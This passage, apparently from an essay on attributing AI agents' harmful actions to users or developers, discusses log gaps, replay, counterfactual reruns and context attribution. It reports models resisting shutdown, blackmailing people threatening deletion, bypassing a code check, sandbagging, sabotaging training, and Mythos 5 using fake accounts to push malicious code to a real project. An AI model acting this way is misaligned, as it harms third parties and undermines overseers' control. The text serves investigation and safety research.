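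The transcript's format can also mislead. When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript labels the task as a message from the "user", though the agent wrote it. A transcript can also include material the user never saw. With some providers, including Google, OpenClaw shows the user only the final answer, not the reasoning or the details of tool calls. The user might therefore not have known about a plan to cancel somebody's booking, even if it appears in the transcript.

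### What is missing

The biggest gap in the records is the model's input, which OpenClaw does not save. Each time an agent calls the model, OpenClaw assembles a long text from the system prompt, memory files, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. A list of the files that went into it sometimes survives, but it may describe only the latest call. In long sessions, OpenClaw also replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so the model may not have seen the user's original words.

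Memory and settings keep changing after the incident. The transcript records the agent's own edits to a file, so investigators can partly rebuild old versions, but it doesn't record edits the user made directly. Suppose a user wrote "solve problems without asking me" in the persona file, then deleted the line a week after the harm. The timestamp would show that the file had changed but not what the user deleted, and the missing line might explain much of the agent's boldness.

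The agent's reasoning is often missing as well. OpenClaw can save only what the model's provider sends back, and Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. On recent Claude models the summary is off by default, and the response contains an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, with summaries only for customers who ask for them. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful and comprehensive, but they had no full reasoning to compare them with.

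A user's disk may therefore hold the agent's complete reasoning, encrypted so that only the developer can read it. Anthropic's servers decrypt it whenever the conversation continues, so the company could presumably decrypt it for a court.

### Why the same request leaves different traces

Even with every input they could control held fixed, Gruber and Hilgert could not make OpenClaw behave identically from run to run. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of tasks that it checks periodically. They name three sources of variation:

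- *Sampling.* The model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning and different tools.
- *Context assembly.* Memory files and other workspace content change between runs, so the model's input differs slightly even when the user's message doesn't. The reminder example depended on this.
- *Outside services.* A website may respond differently an hour later.

Some traces stayed the same, including configuration files and the folder layout. The model's writing and choices varied, and those are the traces that matter for attribution. For instance, a missing scheduled job does not prove that nobody asked for a reminder.

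### How exact a replay can be

"Replay" can mean playing back a recording or running the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that plays back a recording. It saves every response from the model and its tools and reuses them instead of calling the model again, so the playback is exact. An investigator can use it to inspect the agent's state at any step, but not to find out what the agent would have done if it had received a gentler message, because the recording has no response to that message.

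Running the model again brings the randomness back. Investigators could try to remove it by fixing the *seed*, the number that determines the random draws, or by always choosing the most likely next word, but the output can still change. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced this largely to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally the difference changes a word, and then the text that follows it.

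In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server altered the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems, or 2.5%. Agents make many model calls in a row, and the chance that a rerun will differ grows with each call. If each of 40 calls had an independent 2.5% chance of coming out differently, about 64% of reruns would differ from the original at some point.

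Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the seed and M the model. D is the deployment, meaning the serving software, the chips and how the model is spread across them. T is a set of tuning values, and B is the state of the batch. Nobody could reconstruct B months later, because it includes other customers' requests. The Detent system fixes in advance the choices that would otherwise depend on B, so the output no longer depends on it. With the other five terms held constant, two large open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) repeated seeded runs bit for bit.

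Exact replay used to slow servers substantially. *CoRun* (2026), which offers a different remedy, found that the standard method can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per unit of text as ordinary serving, while the deterministic modes in existing software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Exact replay is therefore now practical for whoever runs the server, provided they set it up before the incident and kept the seed and the settings. Most operators probably haven't, since *BlockLock* (2026) observes that current serving systems do not provide reproducibility in practice.

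Outsiders have fewer options with a hosted model, which they can reach only through the provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude, no longer accepts the settings that control sampling. For such models, Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. A model on the investigator's own machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, replayed exactly.

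Exact replay is a very good check on the records, because if the logged inputs reproduce a long output word for word, they are almost certainly complete and unaltered. It is less useful for attribution, because it only repeats the same run, and measuring what an instruction contributed requires many runs with different seeds.

The agent's environment is harder to restore than the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun that calls a live service whose data has since changed does not test the same thing as one that uses saved responses. The gym's waiting list has certainly changed since the summer, and the flaw may be gone. Saved responses help only until the rerun agent does something the original didn't, such as opening a different page. After that, investigators need a working copy of the booking system. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating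 why models misbehave, suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses. That takes less work, but the simulated responses may differ from what the real website would have returned.

### Who holds what

The same essay names the transcript and snapshots of the file system as the minimum for a rerun. In a dispute between a user and a developer, the full set is spread across both sides and some third parties:

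| Item | Who usually has it | How it can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The user, or the deployer of a hosted agent | Deletion or editing |
| Snapshot of files, settings and memory | The user or deployer, if anyone made one | The agent keeps overwriting them |
| Full text sent to the model | The developer, for a limited time | Routine deletion |
| Unencrypted reasoning | The developer | Routine deletion |
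| Model version | The developer, or anyone for an open-weight model | Retirement |
| Seed, sampling settings and serving software | Whoever runs the model | Nobody logged them |
| Tool responses | The user, in the transcript; the website's owner, in its own logs | Websites change |

The developer's copy of the prompt could supply the main record missing from the user's disk, but only for a short time. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law requires longer, so they may be gone if a victim takes two months to find a lawyer. Some customers also have permission to keep their content out of those logs.

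Recording everything in advance would help, but recordings may contain secrets or personal data. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool that records agents' runs for testing, therefore removes sensitive values before saving anything. That is sensible for software testing, but in Andrew's case the removed values might include the name on the cancelled booking.

### When the developer retires the model

Developers withdraw old models quickly compared with the pace of a lawsuit. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, after which requests to that model fail. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. Some partner platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own dates, so a model may remain available there a little longer. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview versions.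 Its o3 and GPT-5 models are due to shut down on 11 December 2026, though some customers may be able to pay for continued access.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the internal numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Investigators can therefore still rerun a retired model, but only with the developer's cooperation or under a court order. Running the recommended replacement would test a different model. Users can keep their own copy of an open-weight model and rerun it without the developer.

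Access can be restricted even before a model is retired. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API for its newest models rejects a conversation if somebody has changed the system prompt, tools or messages that came before a piece of saved reasoning. This is meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. For some of these models, the rule applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

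An investigator can still replace the user's last message and let the agent continue from there. But to test a different system prompt, they would have to discard the agent's earlier reasoning, so the test would change two things at once. On four recent models, the saved reasoning works only in the account that created it or a linked one, so an expert working for the stranger would need the agent's owner to cooperate.

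### What only the developer has

None of these records show how the model developed its habits. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence an AI system leaves at each of seven stages, from planning and data collection to everyday use. Training alone can leave checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way), training settings and performance measurements. Investigators could test successive checkpoints to see when a model began taking unauthorised shortcuts. The developer holds almost all of this material, although data suppliers may have copies of what they sold.

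Developers often try many training configurations and keep the most successful, so Staeves and colleagues conclude that investigators cannot reliably infer what a developer intended from a training choice. They advise starting with the company's policies, audits and test results, which need no special techniques, and examining the model itself only as a last resort.

They tried their list on the US investigation into the 2018 crash of a self-driving Uber test car, which examined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver. Most of the 30 relevant items in the public file were policies, procedures and similar documents. This gives some hope that investigators can avoid examining a model's internals, although in this case they did not have to determine whether the car had acted on the driver's words, because the driver's job was to watch the road.

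That is the central question for agents, and Staeves and colleagues are much less optimistic about it. They judge that established techniques can show what a user typed and what an AI system did, but that linking the system's actions to the user's input requires new techniques. Investigators can obtain the evidence but lack a reliable way to analyse it.

Explanation methods, which try to show how and why a model produced an output, might fill that gap. Staeves and colleagues report that nobody has evaluated their forensic value. Most of these methods need the original input, which OpenClaw does not save, and their results have an unknown margin of error that would be hard to defend in court. Staeves and colleagues were judging the state of the field and did not test any particular method, so their judgement leaves open how well each one would do on cases where the right answer is known.

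## Rerunning the agent with a changed instruction

Investigators can test how an instruction affects an agent's behavior without explaining what goes on inside the agent. In a *counterfactual rerun*, they put the agent back in the same situation, change one part of its instructions and see whether it still does the harmful thing. Because an agent can act differently on identical inputs, they run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often the harmful act occurs.

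For Andrew's agent, the steps would be:

1. Restore the agent's files, settings and conversation as they stood just before his second message, and connect it to a working copy of the gym's booking system.
2. Choose the alternative message and decide what counts as the act, both before the first run.
3. Run the original and the alternative message several hundred times each, with a new seed every time.
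4. Compare the two rates, and report the difference with an interval that shows how much of it could be luck.

More runs give a more precise estimate of how much the instruction affects the agent's behaviour. In the invented example from earlier, the model gained unauthorised access in 40% of runs with the actual instruction and 10% with a milder one. The 95% confidence interval for that 30-point difference is about 5 to 55 points with 20 runs of each instruction, and about 22 to 38 points with 200 runs of each.

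In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models in simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model. They consider that enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but not to rank models. In one scenario, GPT-5.4 took an unauthorised step in 5 of its 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 11% to 47%.

Investigators can also restart the agent from different points in its record. Suppose the cancellation occurred in 5% of runs restarted just after Andrew's message, but in 80% of runs restarted after the agent had found the flaw. Finding the flaw would then be the decisive step. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests searching long transcripts this way, repeatedly halving the stretch that could contain that step.

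### The shutdown experiments

The most closely studied example began with Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Palisade gave models a series of easy maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut down the machine. A model that allowed the shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and carried on, which looked rather like a survival instinct.

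In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind built a close copy of the test to find out why. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Instructions to solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown until the notice | 7% |
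| The same, plus advance warning of a possible shutdown and an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| The same, plus a statement that allowing the shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown request arriving only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

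Gemini often failed this test by trying to hand in its answers early or save its work, so a failure did not always mean sabotage. The jump from 7% to 84% is too large to be chance, since the 95% intervals run from about 6% to 9% and from 82% to 86%.

The last two rows are evidence against a survival instinct. A model with a strong survival instinct should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped, and kept resisting after it finished the problems, but Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid shutdown under either of the clarified versions, in over 500 runs. Like Gemini, they complied every time the request came after the task.

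A perfect score still leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the data can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 1,000 runs that gives 0.3%, and for 500 runs 0.6%. At 0.3%, a company whose agents met this situation 100,000 times a day could see 300 failures a day, which would still be consistent with the table.

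The third condition also changed more than the order of priorities. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted this as a failure, so they told the model to keep asking for problems. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. They could have separated the two effects by adding each sentence alone, but they didn't need to do so to see whether clear instructions could end the resistance.

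### Why Palisade's figures are higher

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's own, much larger study of thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. Clearer instructions generally reduced resistance there too, but didn't always end it. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to.

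*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports how often models resisted shutdown under different instructions. Without an instruction to allow shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

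The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not report results for Grok 4, the most stubborn of these three models. Their prompts also worked better than Palisade's clarified wording when they tried both in their own copy of the test. The difference in measures can't explain the gap, because Palisade counted only successful interference as a failure, while Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any delay, a stricter measure that should have produced more failures.

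A small replication points the same way. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompts, with an interval of 8% to 22%. Palisade had measured 23.4%. With DeepMind's wording in Palisade's environment, the rate was zero in another 100 runs, though the true rate could be as high as 3%. The project changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

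In Palisade's study, Schlatter and colleagues were also surprised to find that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. A deployer that puts the right prohibition in its system prompt might therefore get less obedience than a user who types the same words. The instruction's meaning doesn't explain this difference, so the difference is attributable to the model.

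### What a clearer prompt can't settle

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance they saw. The user wanted the model to finish the problems and also to allow the shutdown, and the instructions didn't make clear which mattered more. Gemini's reasoning text supports this explanation. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned completing the task or at least saving its progress. In 89% of those failures, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda call this a risk of accidents rather than a model pursuing its own agenda, though they accept that the model could also have a mild, hidden preference for survival.

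Palisade replied that it had never claimed the behaviour came from a survival drive. It thinks the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, so the two teams agree more than the headlines suggested.

The sharper disagreement is with critics who think "ambiguity" misidentifies the cause. Nobody told the model to prevent a shutdown. It inferred that a shutdown would interfere with its task and that it could prevent one. On this view, a model will reason similarly about other obstacles, and forbidding a particular step only stops that step. Some critics also doubt that the advance warning was very ambiguous, since a pupil told to leave an exam if the fire alarm rings wouldn't disconnect the alarm to finish.

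Clarifying the prompt should remove the act whether the model was confused about its priorities or was determined to finish but gives more weight to explicit orders. The fall to zero is about equally probable on either account (the likelihood ratio, in legal terms, is close to 1), so we can't use it to decide between them.

The same would happen in Andrew's case. Suppose adding "don't affect other customers" to his instruction eliminated the cancellations. The experiment would support both the developer's claim that Andrew's omission caused the harm and Andrew's claim that no one should have to tell an agent this.

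Of the other tests that could do better, comparing models is the easiest, and Palisade's figures already allow it. GPT-5 and o3 almost always obeyed the instruction to comply, while Grok 4 mostly ignored it. GPT-5 and o3 were able to interfere, since they did so in around nine out of ten runs without the instruction. Most of Grok 4's 72% must therefore come from Grok 4 itself. The comparison is much less informative about the runs without the instruction, in which all three models resisted, because they may share a habit from similar training.

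Researchers could test whether the wording was clear by showing the instructions to a few dozen people and asking what they would do when the notice appeared. If nearly everyone would let the machine shut down, the wording was clear enough, and the problem is how models interpret it. If people split evenly, whoever wrote the instruction bears more responsibility.

A developer could also run the same prompt on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If resistance were rare before and common after, that would be the most direct evidence of the developer's contribution.

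Researchers can also remove the model's supposed reason for acting without giving it a new order. The control in which shutdown came after the maths problems did this, and it is more informative about a survival motive than any of the clarified prompts. *why did my model do that* used the same approach on o3's *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance in a test, and found two independent changes that eliminated it. Neither change explicitly told the model to stop sandbagging, so obedience to an order can't explain the result.

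Finally, researchers could compare a specific prohibition with a general instruction, such as "always put the user's intentions first". A model that only needed reminding of its priorities might respond to either. A critic of the DeepMind study predicted that the general instruction would fail, and Nanda agreed but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a model can't tell what the user intends in such an odd situation, and that it sometimes decides that defeating the shutdown is the real test. This is the weakest of the five tests because a failure of the general instruction would be hard to interpret.

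The way researchers find their examples is also a problem, because with enough attempts somebody can find a prompt that produces almost any behaviour and another that removes it. Palisade says it found the shutdown result on roughly its second attempt, which makes the result more convincing than if it had taken a thousand. Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched deliberately for failures and often adjusted the details to the model they were testing. A low failure rate for another model may only mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. In a lawsuit, each side's expert should have to disclose how many prompts they tried.

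### From rates to reasons

Reruns show which changes affect how often the model takes the action, but investigators usually also want to know why it acted. Researchers now call this kind of investigation *model forensics*. They care most about distinguishing a mistake, in which the model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violates the user's intent.

Whether the model misunderstood an instruction or ignored it is a different question from whether its action came from the user or the developer, but the two are connected. If the model misunderstood, the instruction may have been misleading, which points back to the person who wrote it. If the model understood the instruction and ignored it, the wording didn't mislead it, though better wording might have restrained it.

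*Model Incrimination* proposes a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the model's reasoning text for hypotheses about what drove the action, then test each hypothesis by changing the prompt or the environment. The reasoning text may be inaccurate, but it is used only to suggest hypotheses. The researchers practised on six agentic environments in which models behave in concerning ways.

Investigators have good reason to begin with several hypotheses. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have an ostensibly innocent explanation. In one, people threatened to delete Claude Opus 4.1, and it blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The prompt included a sentence asking the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When researchers removed that sentence, the rate fell to 18%. Whoever wrote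 the sentence clearly contributed a lot to the blackmail, but 18% is still a high rate, and the remaining blackmail doesn't seem innocent.

In another case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot AI, to improve a different model's general ability at maths, and gave it sample problems to check its progress. It often cheated by writing the answers to those problems into its solution. When the software required it to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay attributes the cheating to poor judgement. That is plausible, but the model could also infer from the requirement that somebody disapproves of the practice and may be looking for it.

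This kind of side effect is common. The essay names two further ways a changed prompt can mislead. The change may remove only part of the factor, or the factor may matter only in combination with others. An earlier investigation shows how the second can happen. Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model, had to improve a fundraising email for a company in Myanmar. The company's files showed that its main customer used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model raised this in the email to investors. Removing the ethical content cut the rate to 35%, and removing several possible reasons together cut it to about 3%.

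Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first. After the researchers removed other reasons for the act from the prompt, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. The drop is small, but an investigator who tested the country only in the original prompt would have concluded that it was irrelevant. In a dispute over an agent's action, an investigator would therefore need to test changes to the user's message and the system prompt both separately and together, since either one alone might have been enough to trigger the act.

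Nobody knows the true reason for any of these actions, so *Model Incrimination* relies on convergence, meaning that the investigators accept an explanation if several independent experiments support it. This is sensible, and it is how people investigate most things, but it doesn't produce an error rate because no one can count how often convergent findings were wrong. The experiments may also be less independent than they look if they all take place in the same artificial environment.

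*If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes testing methods on pairs of cases that look identical but have different known causes. In a rough first attempt, one model had a hidden task to send $500 to an address that differed by one letter from a friend's. A second model paid the friend as asked, and the researchers then edited its record so that the friend's address had the same odd spelling throughout. Both records show money going to the odd address, but a sound method should incriminate only the first model.

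The same design could be used to test whether investigators can tell if an action came from the user or the developer. Researchers could put an unauthorised habit into half of a set of agents through the prompt and into the other half through training, then give the agents to investigators who don't know which is which. The share of wrong answers would be an error rate like those that experts in other forensic fields have to report.

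### Did Kimi misunderstand, or not bother?

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also describes using the protocol on a simple coding job. A user asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check for a certain type of error to a software library, add a small marker file and save the result. The library was already full of such errors, so the new check blocked the save. Kimi could either fix them all or get around the check, which the prompt did not allow. It got around the check in 13% of runs.

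The workaround is an introduced choice, because the instruction excluded it. Kimi could also do the job without cheating, as it did in 87% of runs. The user might still be partly responsible if the instruction had led Kimi to think that it should leave the old errors alone. But the reasoning text suggested a different explanation, because Kimi remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

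The investigators tested a prediction from each explanation. If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should cheat less often as the number of errors falls, and the workarounds did decline smoothly when the investigators reduced that number. If Kimi had misread the instruction, it should sometimes answer that the errors ought to stay when asked about the situation as if it concerned someone else, but it never did.

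The second test is particularly useful for telling a user's contribution from a developer's, and it would be easy to repeat in Andrew's case. Investigators could describe the gym's waiting list to the same model in a fresh conversation and ask whether an assistant with his instruction should cancel a stranger's booking. If the answer was nearly always no, but the agent cancelled the booking anyway, the wording had not misled it. If the answer was often yes, Andrew's message would look more ambiguous, at least for this model, and the investigators should ask people the same question.

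The investigators next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. If it did, they expected it to hide what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, with a narrow option that would miss the workaround and a broad one that would expose it. Kimi did not choose the narrow option more often after cheating than after doing the job properly.

The essay is right to treat this result cautiously. Kimi may have suspected a test, or not understood what the choice of review meant. It may also have known that it was cheating and been unwilling to conceal it. The essay concludes that Kimi was really avoiding work and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, though it says the investigators could easily be wrong about the second point. In general, it advises reading little into a failed prediction unless the same test has caught a model known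 to be guilty.

It is uncertain whether Kimi knew it was doing wrong, but that matters less for a user accused of causing the workaround, because the tests on effort and misreading already indicate that the user's wording was not to blame. Whether Kimi knew does affect how worried its developer should be, and perhaps how a court would view the developer's safeguards.

### When the model suspects a test

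All of these methods rely on an agent behaving in a rerun as it would in ordinary use. It may not, because some models detect that they may be in a test. In a scenario about sabotage at an AI company, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned this possibility in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5. No model outside the Gemini family did so in more than 2.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, so reruns would understate the danger. It may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a game where nobody can get hurt, and reruns would then overstate the danger. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work showing that Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats its environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences.

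An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how extreme the second reaction can be. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm.

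Here the developer could have made the familiar argument that the instructions were unclear. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, by AISI's account, the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had written the task and Anthropic had trained the model, so this was a small dispute over whether the agents' actions came from the user or the developer, though the two organisations investigated in parallel and did not go to court.

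Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation for AISI in simulated copies. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

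That second result weakens the argument about unclear instructions, as the third-person question did for Kimi. A model that can correctly say who would get hurt has the information it needs to hold back. The direct question may have drawn attention to a harm that the model had overlooked during the task, but a tendency to overlook harm to strangers until somebody asks about it would still be a fault in the model rather than the instruction. The fault may be widespread, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers.

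Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right for legal purposes too. Arguing that the model acted that way only because it represented the rerun as fake is a weak defence if it also represented the real event as fake.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because their training improved or because they recognised the evaluation. A developer might want to show a court that its new version leaves strangers' bookings alone, as evidence that a safer model was possible or that it has since fixed the problem. If the new version also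 recognises tests more often, a lower rate of interfering with bookings could reflect either better training or recognition of the test.

Researchers can partly check for this by comparing runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with a training run in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test (58%) and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't (50%). With so few runs, those rates are too close to distinguish. Kimi K2.5 likewise behaved almost identically whether or not it remarked that the fundraising scenario might be artificial. These checks are somewhat reassuring, but they catch only suspicion that the model puts into words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents are weakening,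 some faster than they expected.

One advantage of a rerun after a real incident over an invented scenario is that investigators can start from the actual record. Andrew's agent would see his messages, its own earlier bookings and the gym's real replies, with no made-up details to arouse suspicion. This advantage lasts until the agent takes a new step and a copy of the booking system has to produce the reply. If the agent never cancels anyone's place after that, the developer would still have to show that it mistook the copy for the real system.

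## Tracing an action to parts of the prompt and to training data

A rerun tests one change at a time, and somebody has to think of the change first. By the time Andrew's agent cancelled the booking, the text sent to the model probably contained a system prompt, saved notes, his messages, the agent's earlier steps and pages from the gym's website. *Attribution methods* score all these passages together, so investigators don't have to guess which one mattered. Other attribution methods trace the action back to the developer's training data. It isn't safe to conclude that a high score for the user's message favours the developer, or that a high score for the training data favours the user.

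### Removing passages from the prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, set out a method that later studies often use as a baseline:

1. Split the prompt into passages, such as sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them and compute the probability that the model would still produce the recorded output. Do this at least a few dozen times, with a new selection each time.
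3. Convert each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear model better.
4. Fit the model: log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. Here v_i is 1 if passage i stayed in and 0 if it was deleted. The weight w_i is the score of passage i.

A few passages usually account for most of an output, so the fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, which keeps the number of deletions low. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

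Step 2 takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Investigators feed it the recorded output, and it computes how probable each word was. For an agent, they would score only the tool call that caused the harm.

Suppose the prompt has three passages: a system prompt that tells the agent to solve problems without asking, the message "Move me up the list", and a web page showing other members' booking numbers. These probabilities are invented:

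| Passages kept | Probability of the cancellation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| System prompt | 0.1% |
| Web page | 0.2% |
| System prompt and web page | 0.5% |
| User message | 1% |
| System prompt and user message | 2% |
| User message and web page | 15% |
| All three | 40% |

With only three passages, investigators can try all eight combinations. Each passage's weight is then the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. The weights are 0.7 for the system prompt, 2.2 for the web page and 3.7 for the user message. The system prompt therefore roughly doubles the odds, the page multiplies them by about 9 and the message multiplies them by about 39.

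The message's score of 39 is misleading support for the developer's case. Without the message the agent has no task, so the message would also score highly for every harmless booking the agent made. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that deleting the question disrupts any answer, so the question can get overwhelming credit even when the informative material is elsewhere. Replacing the message with a milder one would be fairer than deleting it, but this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

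The linear model also predicts 23% for the full prompt instead of 40%, because it adds a separate weight for each of the three passages and can't account for how they reinforce each other. Like Shapley shares, the weights divide the effect of this interaction among the passages by a rule that no measurement supports.

The method is much better at finding planted commands. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid an attacker's instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them first in more than 95% of cases. The tests used single answers from small models, but both the user and the developer would benefit from knowing whether a third party had hijacked the agent.

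### Passages that duplicate each other

In the earlier example of redundant instructions, the system prompt contains "never come back without a result" and the user's message contains "whatever it takes". If either line alone raises the probability of the cancellation from 1% to 40%, and both together raise it no further, then deleting one line changes nothing. A *leave-one-out* test, which deletes one passage at a time, would therefore give both lines a score of zero, although deleting both would lower the probability to 1%.

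Random deletion does better because it sometimes removes both lines. In this example it gives each line a weight of 2.1, half of the 4.2 that either would get without the other. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found a similar split in real documents. When there was a second copy of the key fact, ContextCite gave the main passage about a third of its usual score, but the scores of all the copies added up to roughly the usual total.

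The same study hid facts from four models after they had answered questions correctly. The models still gave 76% to 94% of those answers when one copy of the fact was hidden, but only 20% to 53% when every copy was hidden. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, but the gap was large for all four. Searching for copies automatically and hiding them together closed 78% of the gap for three of the models. The search still missed many copies, so an investigator should also look for them by hand.

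The model's weights can also contain information that appears in the prompt. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero because the model had already learned the same information in training. They tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, and found that none could reliably distinguish the prompt's contribution from that of the weights. A low score for a web page describing the gym's flaw could therefore mean that the page was irrelevant, or that the model would have tried the same trick without it.

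Replacing a fact in the prompt works better than deleting it for telling whether a model used the prompt or its training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a value in the passages given to a model, such as a date, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value, and had relied on its training if it repeated the original. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of checkable claims came from training, depending on the model. Leave-one-out scores, which are based on deletion, could barely separate these claims from those that came from the passages. They reached 0.54 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

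An investigator could change the booking numbers on a copy of the gym's page and see which number the agent sends. That would show where the agent got the number, but not why it cancelled anything. The change might also reveal the test to the agent. In about a quarter of its records, the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested objected that the source looked wrong.

### Attention and gradients

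Two other kinds of score need less computation and no deletions. *Attention weights* are numbers, computed as the model runs, that set how much information the model passes from each earlier word to each later one. A *gradient* measures how fast the probability of the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly.

Attention weights and gradients don't directly measure how much a part of the prompt affected the output. Attention weights show where information moved, but that information may have had no effect. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, so it may not predict the effect of deleting a whole sentence. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite beat both methods. Attention came close with one model and did badly with the other.

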